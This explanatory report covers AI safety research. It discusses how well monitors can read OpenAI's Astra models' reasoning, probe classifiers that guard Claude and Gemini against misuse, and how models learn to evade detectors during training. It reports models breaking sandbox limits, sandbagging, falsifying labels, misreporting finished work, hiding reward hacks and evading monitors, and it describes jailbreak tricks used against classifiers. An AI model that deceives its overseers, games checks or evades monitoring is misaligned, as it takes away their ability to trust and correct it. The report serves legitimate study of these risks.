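Outside testers found more mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

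The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often Astra went out of bounds. In one comparison in the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

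Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples, depending on the effort setting. Apollo therefore judged that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

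### What a monitor can still see

OpenAI measured monitorability with its 2025 suite. It gave the monitor only the chain of thought in some runs, only the actions and final answers in others, and everything in the rest.

Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and those given everything generally did worse too. But monitors given only actions and answers did better on Astra. Part of that improvement was real, because on two of the tests Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them.

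Most of the decline in monitorability comes from shorter chains of thought. At the same effort setting, Astra writes a much shorter chain of thought than Sol and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, most of the gap closed, but it remained in two tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for each answer. On a coding test, Astra also described its workarounds in milder terms than Sol, which more openly called them ways around a constraint.

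Comparing reasoning chains of equal length helps explain why Astra is harder to monitor, but a monitor in real use has only the chain that Astra writes. Writing shorter chains saves tokens and also makes Astra harder to monitor.

Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that its no-CoT time horizon, the length of task it can complete this way, may have grown about tenfold. Switching reasoning off would leave a monitor with only Astra's actions to check, and OpenAI has no current plans to offer that setting. But even with reasoning on, Astra can write little and rely on the same ability.

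The results above concern ordinary conditions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it succeeded more often than Sol. It could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors on simulated sabotage tasks. Monitors with access to the model's actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. A monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing when it was set to catch as much as possible with little regard for false alarms.

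OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in innocent-looking text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought. This is somewhat reassuring, but the range of such tasks is growing.

### Control over the chain of thought

Six months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI had been much more confident. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of CoT controllability, or how often a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The idea is that a model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning from a monitor either.

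In tests of 13 models, no current frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The same models had far more control over their final answers, where they followed comparable instructions 38–69% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

More training also seemed to reduce controllability, which fell more than tenfold in one 7-billion-parameter open model over the course of reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning reduced it too. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, though it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It called the test a "canary", meaning an early warning.

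The warning came with Astra. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the share that followed the instruction was:

| Model | CoT controllability (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

OpenAI compares only chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control, and Astra's short chains would otherwise have exaggerated its advantage. For the same reason, Astra's 60.9% is not directly comparable with the 0.3% that The Decoder reports for GPT-5.4 Thinking on chains of 10,000 characters. The increase held across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction.

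Two examples show what the scores mean. When told to alternate capital and small letters in its chain of thought, GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction but then reasoned normally. Astra wrote out a whole physics calculation in alternating letters and got the right answer. When told not to reason about a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk instead and still answered correctly. It could do this because it did not need the written reasoning to find the answer, so a model's control over its reasoning is connected to its ability to do without it.

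The test still measures whether a model follows an instruction, not whether it is inclined to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that in OpenAI's later research, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

### What caused the decline

In September, OpenAI could rule out some explanations for the rise in controllability but had not identified the cause. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and "quite confident" that architecture changes did not account for the difference. Controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study found, along with no-CoT capability.

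*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 10 November 2026) separated the effects of four parts of a model's development. It used no-CoT capability and controllability as indirect measures of monitorability.

- In pretraining, lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought.
- Some changes in architecture improve it too.
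- Reinforcement learning can increase controllability.
- Training on model-generated data can also increase controllability.

The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

In September, OpenAI claimed only that architecture did not explain the rise in controllability. The November study links some architectural changes to no-CoT capability, the other factor that weakens monitoring. Looping could therefore have contributed to the decline even if OpenAI's claim was right.

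The perplexity finding matters most because every developer tries to reduce perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity (the average loss per token) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45% or more.

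Better prediction raises no-CoT capability because people leave most of their working out of what they write. A brochure might say that a hall with 17 rows of 24 seats holds 408 people without showing the multiplication. A model can predict "408" reliably only if it does the multiplication in its activations. Suppose a model that cannot multiply gives "408" a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0, and a model that can multiply gives it 90%, for a loss of 0.1. If "408" is one token in a passage of 1,000, the ability to multiply lowers the average loss by only 0.003.

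Pretraining rewards many unwritten calculations like this one, in arithmetic, computer code and arguments that skip a step. A developer who only wants better predictions therefore also gets more hidden reasoning, though some of the improvement in perplexity comes from knowing more facts and imitating style better.

Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that has less need to write out its reasoning. Rewarding correct answers doesn't train the model to write out a step it can already do silently, and any pressure to save tokens favors leaving the step out. This is the weakness in Korbak and colleagues' 2025 argument from necessity, which holds only for problems too long to solve in one forward pass. Better pretraining leaves fewer such problems, even if the number of layers stays the same.

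Evidence from outside OpenAI is consistent with this but does not prove it. draganover collects results in which a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what its fine-tuned versions can do without a chain of thought. Models that predict text better also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of better prediction.

The timing also fits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's figures as showing little pretraining progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and a sharp improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Controllability was still close to zero in GPT-5.4 and rose soon afterwards. But these are only a few models, and much else about their training may have changed. He also warns that perplexity depends on the data and on how a model splits text into tokens.

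### The dispute over looping

The first critics responded to The Information's report, before OpenAI had published any test results. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. If Astra's hidden depth is close to GPT-4's, OpenAI has adopted a technique that could cross that line but has not yet used it to go far beyond earlier models.

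Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, raised a more practical objection. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Wildeford told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. If a developer makes chains of thought less informative, such incidents become harder to investigate.

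Other critics worried more about Astra's successors than about Astra itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a developer can raise the number of loops later, under pressure from competitors, and that other firms may copy the method and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, made a similar point to Pachocki, that even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might".

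Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the dispute had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. OpenAI published detailed monitorability results with Astra, including unfavourable ones, but not the depth figures that would let outsiders check Pachocki's reply.

Raschka sees looping as a tiny architectural tweak. He argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and does not stop a model from writing a chain of thought. He is right, and Kahn is wrong that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. The looped Ouro models, for example, write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Raschka adds that a looped model may need to write fewer steps, but that moving to a larger model has the same effect.

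He also gives a reason to doubt that developers will rush to use very deep loops. In Nanbeige's tests, using more than two passes hardly helped and made training much slower and more expensive. If the same is true of frontier models, Greenblatt's dial has only a few useful settings. Nobody has published such a test at that scale.

Raschka's argument is a good defence of looping but offers little reassurance about monitoring. If ordinary scaling has the same effect, monitorability can fall without any new architecture, as OpenAI's November study also suggests. In September, Pachocki already expected monitoring to become harder for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". The early critics may therefore have been right that monitoring is getting harder, even if they misidentified the cause.

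A later post, *astra is hard to monitor*, calls OpenAI's statements on monitoring excellent but objects that they seem to play down how much monitorability has been lost.

### Can alignment scores be trusted when monitoring weakens?

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that alignment is the main safeguard and monitoring is a second layer, so a better aligned model could be safer even if it is harder to monitor. The problem with this argument is that OpenAI relied partly on monitoring to show that Astra was better aligned.

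In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the models' chains of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed more of its severe actions. The true comparison is

ratio of severe actions = (34 / share caught for Astra) / (73 / share caught for Sol)

If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe actions and 60% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 57, and Astra's improvement would be 38% instead of 53%. For the improvement to disappear, the monitor would have to catch Astra's severe actions at less than half the rate it catches Sol's. That seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which a monitor can usually recognise without seeing the model's reasoning. It seems more plausible for subtle ones, such as deliberately poor work.

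The tests that look at what a model did are more reliable, because they can show whether Astra attacked the off-limits system regardless of what it wrote first. OpenAI also built the tests with the reviewer and the barrier after training finished, so Astra could not have learned their answers. These results are good evidence that Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol in similar situations.

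Test results can still mislead if a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This check only accounts for suspicions that the models wrote down, so it becomes less reliable as models write less of their reasoning and become harder to monitor.

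How realistic a test looks therefore matters a great deal. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated Astra record 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Other tests resemble real use less closely. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a November study in which OpenAI checked whether six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. They did so in 57–84% of attempts at one test but in only 5–24% of the real Codex sessions examined.

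More reasoning text does not always help the monitor, either. Exame reports an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, reviewed records of simulated security tasks where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. One possible explanation is that the reasoning gave the monitor a plausible excuse for the violations. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, a risk that AISI raised. OpenAI's report on the test gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the result. The result comes from one monitor and contradicts most earlier findings, in which access to the reasoning helped, so it does not establish a general rule.

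### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

In late September, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. This is some of the best evidence that the alignment tests still work, since a new model failed them and OpenAI withheld it as a result. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

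OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the main safety findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which were less encouraging. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of their reports to users. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors.

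Efficiency improved again, while alignment stayed roughly level and monitorability declined further. Mowshowitz thinks even the steady alignment scores are bad news, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not state the limit at the time, so outsiders could not judge how close GPT-6.2 had come to it.

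## Reading internal activations as a cheap safety monitor

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does, a monitor that reads text has less evidence to check. But the model still computes activations, and a small classifier called a probe can check them for signs of harm. This needs almost no extra compute and doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built such monitors for their commercial models. Probes are the strongest candidate for improving efficiency, interpretability and alignment together, although how much interpretability they provide is debatable.

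### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ( w · x + b )

x is the activation vector at one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a number that shifts the total, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the activations are 2, −1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, and b is −2, the total is 1.8 and the probability is 86%.

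To train a probe, researchers collect examples labelled harmful or harmless, run the model on them, and save the activations. They then adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained such a probe for Claude to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe's input is the activation vectors from every layer, joined end to end.

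One difficulty is that each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token as the model writes it. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the totals over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm, and give each position a weight in the training loss:

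weight of position t = exp(s_t) / sum of exp(s) over all positions

where s_t is the averaged total at position t. If s is −4 in the harmless opening and 2 in the harmful part, a harmful position counts about 400 times as much as a harmless one. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, which teaches the probe to avoid false alarms.

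### What a probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation the probe needs for a model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each of 46 × 4,096 numbers, or about 377,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The table compares the probe with separate language models that read every exchange.

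| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the main model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| Separate model, 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 15% |
| Separate model, 27 billion parameters | 54 billion | 100% |

The probe needs so little compute only because the main model has already computed the activations. Anyone without access to them, such as a customer who uses the model over the internet, would have to run the text through another model first.

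### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models as monitors, one to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the system added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real queries, which limited its use.

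Attackers also found ways around it. Some split a harmful question into fragments, hid them in a long piece of computer code, and asked the model to put them back together. Others had the model answer in riddles or call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that was not given the prompt. Such tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Because the drop varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less.

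Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, a single language model that reads the prompt and the answer together. It was more robust than the two separate classifiers but used 50% more compute.

### Screening everything, escalating a little

A cascade makes most of this compute unnecessary. A cheap monitor screens every exchange, and an expensive one reads only those that the first monitor flags:

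average cost = cost of first monitor + share flagged × cost of second monitor

If the probe checks every exchange with the 27-billion-parameter model above, and the 4-billion-parameter model reads only the 5.5% that the probe flags, monitoring adds 0.0007% + 0.055 × 15%, or about 0.8%, to the main model's compute. Having the 4-billion-parameter model read every exchange would add 15%. Almost all of the 0.8% comes from running the 4-billion-parameter model, so the total would roughly double if the probe flagged twice as many exchanges.

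The first monitor in a cascade can have a high false-alarm rate because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a language model, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. But the second monitor checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first one misses. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the cascade catches about 90% of all attacks.

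For flagged exchanges, Anthropic combines the two monitors' scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the language model's at 0.45. This works better than either monitor alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a language model's than two language models' scores did with each other. The probe alone almost matched the second-stage language model at stopping these attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

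### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four successive designs. They looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Monitoring compute (first design = 100) | High-risk attacks per million attempts | Real queries refused (%) |
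|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Cascade of probe and language model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The final design uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. The probe cut compute by a factor of eight, and the rest of the reduction came from newer language models, better software and the earlier cascade. The table's compute figures are relative to the first design, not the main model. If that design added 23% to the main model's compute, as the 2025 system did, the final one would add about 0.8%.

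The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the first design refused only 0.073%. Adding the probe also raised refusals slightly compared with the cascade of two language models.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker, because attackers found only one high-risk attack on the final design in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the previous cascade's rate, we would expect 1.7 such attacks in the same number of attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. Even at the first design's rate of 18.7 per million attempts, attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. The final design clearly uses much less compute,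 and there is no sign that it is less robust.

Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final design. Nobody in the paid programme found one against the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did find universal strategies against it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Long prompts and unfamiliar attacks

Google DeepMind found that probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is hard because many legitimate security questions look like attacks. The team trained the probes only on fairly short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code.

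The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the attack.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this but causes false alarms, because among a million harmless tokens, at least one is likely to score high by accident. One probe that did this flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers compromised by taking a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and using the highest one. The table shows errors in percent. "Disguised attacks" are harmful requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

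| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Probe, highest tokens | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The chosen probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks but missed about twice as many disguised ones. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their overall score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a product in which attacks are rare, but it hides much of the difference in missed attacks.

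Training on long prompts also helped, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold and gave a similar overall result. A better way of combining the scores was therefore a cheap substitute for training on long prompts. It helped much less with disguised attacks, and the researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Google DeepMind's cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy. These results cover only cyberattacks and only prompts, not the model's answers. They informed Google's decision to use probes in Gemini products.

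### Detecting the model's own misbehaviour

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect misuse, in which a person tries to get harmful help from the model. Misalignment is harder to label, because the model may misbehave on an innocent request. Three studies from 2026 tested whether activations also reveal misalignment.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data with different shares of reward hacking. They trained linear classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features from only the models with 0% and 100% hacking data, then also tested them on the mixtures. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the monitor had F1 scores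 of 0.76 to 0.96 on models trained with some hacking data. F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect. Because the training labels recorded which model wrote an answer, not whether that answer was a hack, the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise the fine-tuning.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels the behaviour itself. It collects 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, with prompts that told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". In some versions, the model could edit the tests. The table shows the extra work each monitor needed and how often it scored a cheating attempt above an honest one on the same problem, where 0.5 is chance.

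| Monitor | Score | Extra tokens | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked to judge | 0.785 | 1,140 | 35.7 |
| Probe after asking the model if it was truthful | 0.993 | 459 | 30.8 |
| Simple features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Probe on existing activations | 0.987 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Existing activations and file features | 0.997 | 0 | 8.4 |

The probe was far better than a language model of the same size and about 11 times faster. But simple features of the files, such as whether the tests had changed, worked almost as well without any activations. The probe's main advantage is that it can work before the files exist. It already scored 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the model's final turn.

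The choice of labels mattered even more. When Jiang and colleagues labeled only successful cheating as positive and failed attempts as negative, the score for detecting attempts on problems with editable tests fell from 0.981 to 0.650 for this probe, and from 0.962 to 0.303 for a simpler one. The simpler probe ranked most attempts below honest work, although it was very good at identifying successful cheating. Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor as a training penalty, which rewards the model for evading it.

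*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested deception in everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of searches, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. The researchers ran transcripts from Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations. A probe for false claims scored 0.979 on the same kind of scale.

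A useful monitor also has to keep false alarms rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. If false alarms were independent across turns, even the 1% threshold would flag about 15% of honest runs of 16 turns, the benchmark's average length, and the 5% threshold would flag 56%. The probe might still work as the first stage of a cascade, but its flags alone would not be reason enough to stop an agent. The method also loses most of the savings in computation, since a second model has to process the whole transcript.

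The three studies suggest that activation monitoring for misaligned behaviour is promising but much less mature than monitoring for misuse. They read activations only from small models. Two of them elicited the bad behaviour or trained it into the model, and the third had few examples of it. A developer who wants to detect a rare kind of sabotage may have no real examples to train a monitor on.

### How much interpretability is this?

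A probe shows that activations contain information that predicts a label, but not that the model uses this information or why it behaves as it does. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers collected many such findings between 2016 and 2019, and warn that people still need to think carefully about what can be concluded from them. Their standard for mechanistic work requires causal tests, so a probe alone doesn't meet it. The probe may respond to something that usually accompanies harm, such as technical chemistry, which would fit the higher rate of false alarms on scientific requests.

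One reply is that a monitor should be judged by its usefulness. A medical test can save lives before anyone understands why it works, and a monitor that stops attacks protects people even if it doesn't explain them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang and colleagues, takes a related view. It criticises research that treats interpretability as an observational science without showing how to use it to improve models, though its own programme still begins by finding the components that cause a behaviour.

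The reply is a convincing reason to use probes, but it doesn't remove the need for explanation. How well a probe catches past attacks is only a rough guide to how well it will catch new ones, as the linear probe that missed 99% of long attacks shows. Kramár and colleagues could fix that failure because they understood how averaging hid the signal. Nobody has a comparable account of why a disguised attack gets past a probe, so developers have to find each weakness by testing. Probes offer a large gain in efficiency and a real gain in safety, but only a small one in interpretability in the usual sense.

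A cascade could narrow that gap. Tools such as the Jacobian lens reveal more about what a model is representing, but they need more compute and a person's attention. A developer could use them only on the few exchanges that a probe flags, much as Anthropic does with its language model. Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's published design includes this step.

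## Using interpretability signals to train models

A probe that screens every exchange for almost no extra compute could also score every answer during training. This would be useful where ordinary rewards fail, since no program can check whether a biography is accurate or whether a model did a task for the right reasons. However, the model could learn to evade the probe while keeping the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

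### Optimising against a detector

No detector catches all bad behaviour, so training that penalises whatever a detector flags leaves some bad behaviour unpenalised. This pushes the model partly towards good behaviour and partly towards bad behaviour that the detector misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about AI systems' thoughts in 2022, in a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

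Suppose a model works honestly on 60% of its coding tasks, cheats openly on 30%, and cheats in a way the detector misses on 10%. Cheating always earns a reward of 1, while honest work succeeds half the time and so earns 0.5 on average. The detector cancels the reward for open cheating. If each round of training multiplies each strategy's share by its average reward and then rescales the total to 100%, the shares change as follows:

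| Round | Honest (%) | Open cheating (%) | Hidden cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| 4 | 27 | 0 | 73 |

Total cheating falls from 40% to 25% after one round, but by the fourth the model cheats on 73% of tasks. The detector raises no alarms after the start, so a developer who counts only alarms would see no difference between the best round and the worst.

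A better detector changes the result. If it also caught 60% of the hidden cheating, that strategy would earn 0.4 on average, less than honest work, and would gradually die out. Roughly, training favours honesty when

chance of detection × penalty + cost of drifting from the original model > extra reward from cheating

The second term is the drift penalty from RLHF, which here discourages disguises that the original model would rarely have written.

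### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on written reasoning in March 2025. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes how they trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor checked its chain of thought for reward hacks, such as passing the tests without writing the required function. Penalising visible intent to cheat helped at first. Under stronger pressure, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

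Not every reward for reasoning has this effect. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who distinguish rewards on the chain of thought that are aligned with the outcome reward, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it. Rewarding a model for checking its arithmetic is aligned, because the checks also improve the answer. Rewarding it for reasoning in English may be orthogonal, because it may not affect the answer. The rewards conflict if the task rewards cheating and the monitor penalises any mention of it, because the model can then earn both rewards only by cheating without mentioning it.

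Baker and colleagues proposed training only on outputs, with graders that never see the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that such training can still produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour, in two ways. A model trained to write safe-looking answers may generalise to writing safe-looking reasoning. Also, because each answer depends on the text before it, harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem and reports that the remedies give a Pareto improvement.

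Developers have also accidentally applied training pressure to the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists technical errors that exposed reasoning to the training signal in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It attributes an earlier case, in Opus 4, to unclear priorities. At OpenAI, 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts in one stage of training were scored by a grader that could see the reasoning.

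That share is small, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how it could still matter. Suppose the model discusses misaligned goals in 0.1% of its attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those attempts. This would affect about 15 attempts in a million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently a slip). The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals and change nothing else, so its monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

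### Probes as penalties

The result of training against a probe depends heavily on how the probe's score is used to update the model's weights. One method is to backpropagate through the probe, which means calculating how each weight affects the score and adjusting the weights to lower it. A linear probe reads only one direction in the activations, so the model can lower the score by moving its activations slightly along that direction while behaving as before. Goodfire is a company that wants to use interpretability to guide training, and its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simple versions of this method teach the model to fool the probe.

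The other method uses the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, without calculating how to change the activations the probe reads. This puts less direct pressure on those activations, but the model can still learn to write text that the probe scores incorrectly.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) studied the second method on coding tasks where a model could cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. It describes three possible outcomes. The model may become honest. It may keep cheating while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects the deception. Or it may keep cheating but add text, usually a justification for the shortcut, that leads the probe to rate the answer as honest.

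The outcome depended jointly on the strength of the detector, the drift penalty and the pressure of training, according to the summary in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. Strong enough drift and probe penalties together could produce honest models. The activations also shifted during reinforcement learning without a probe penalty, so a probe can go out of date even if the developer keeps it out of training.

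In an earlier study, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label answers for preference training, and the results varied widely. When models generated their own answers during training, some learned to evade the detector and deceived users more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the drift penalty was strong enough. Training on a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because a model that keeps writing new answers can happen upon new ways to evade the detector and be rewarded for them, while a fixed set contains only the evasive answers it started with.

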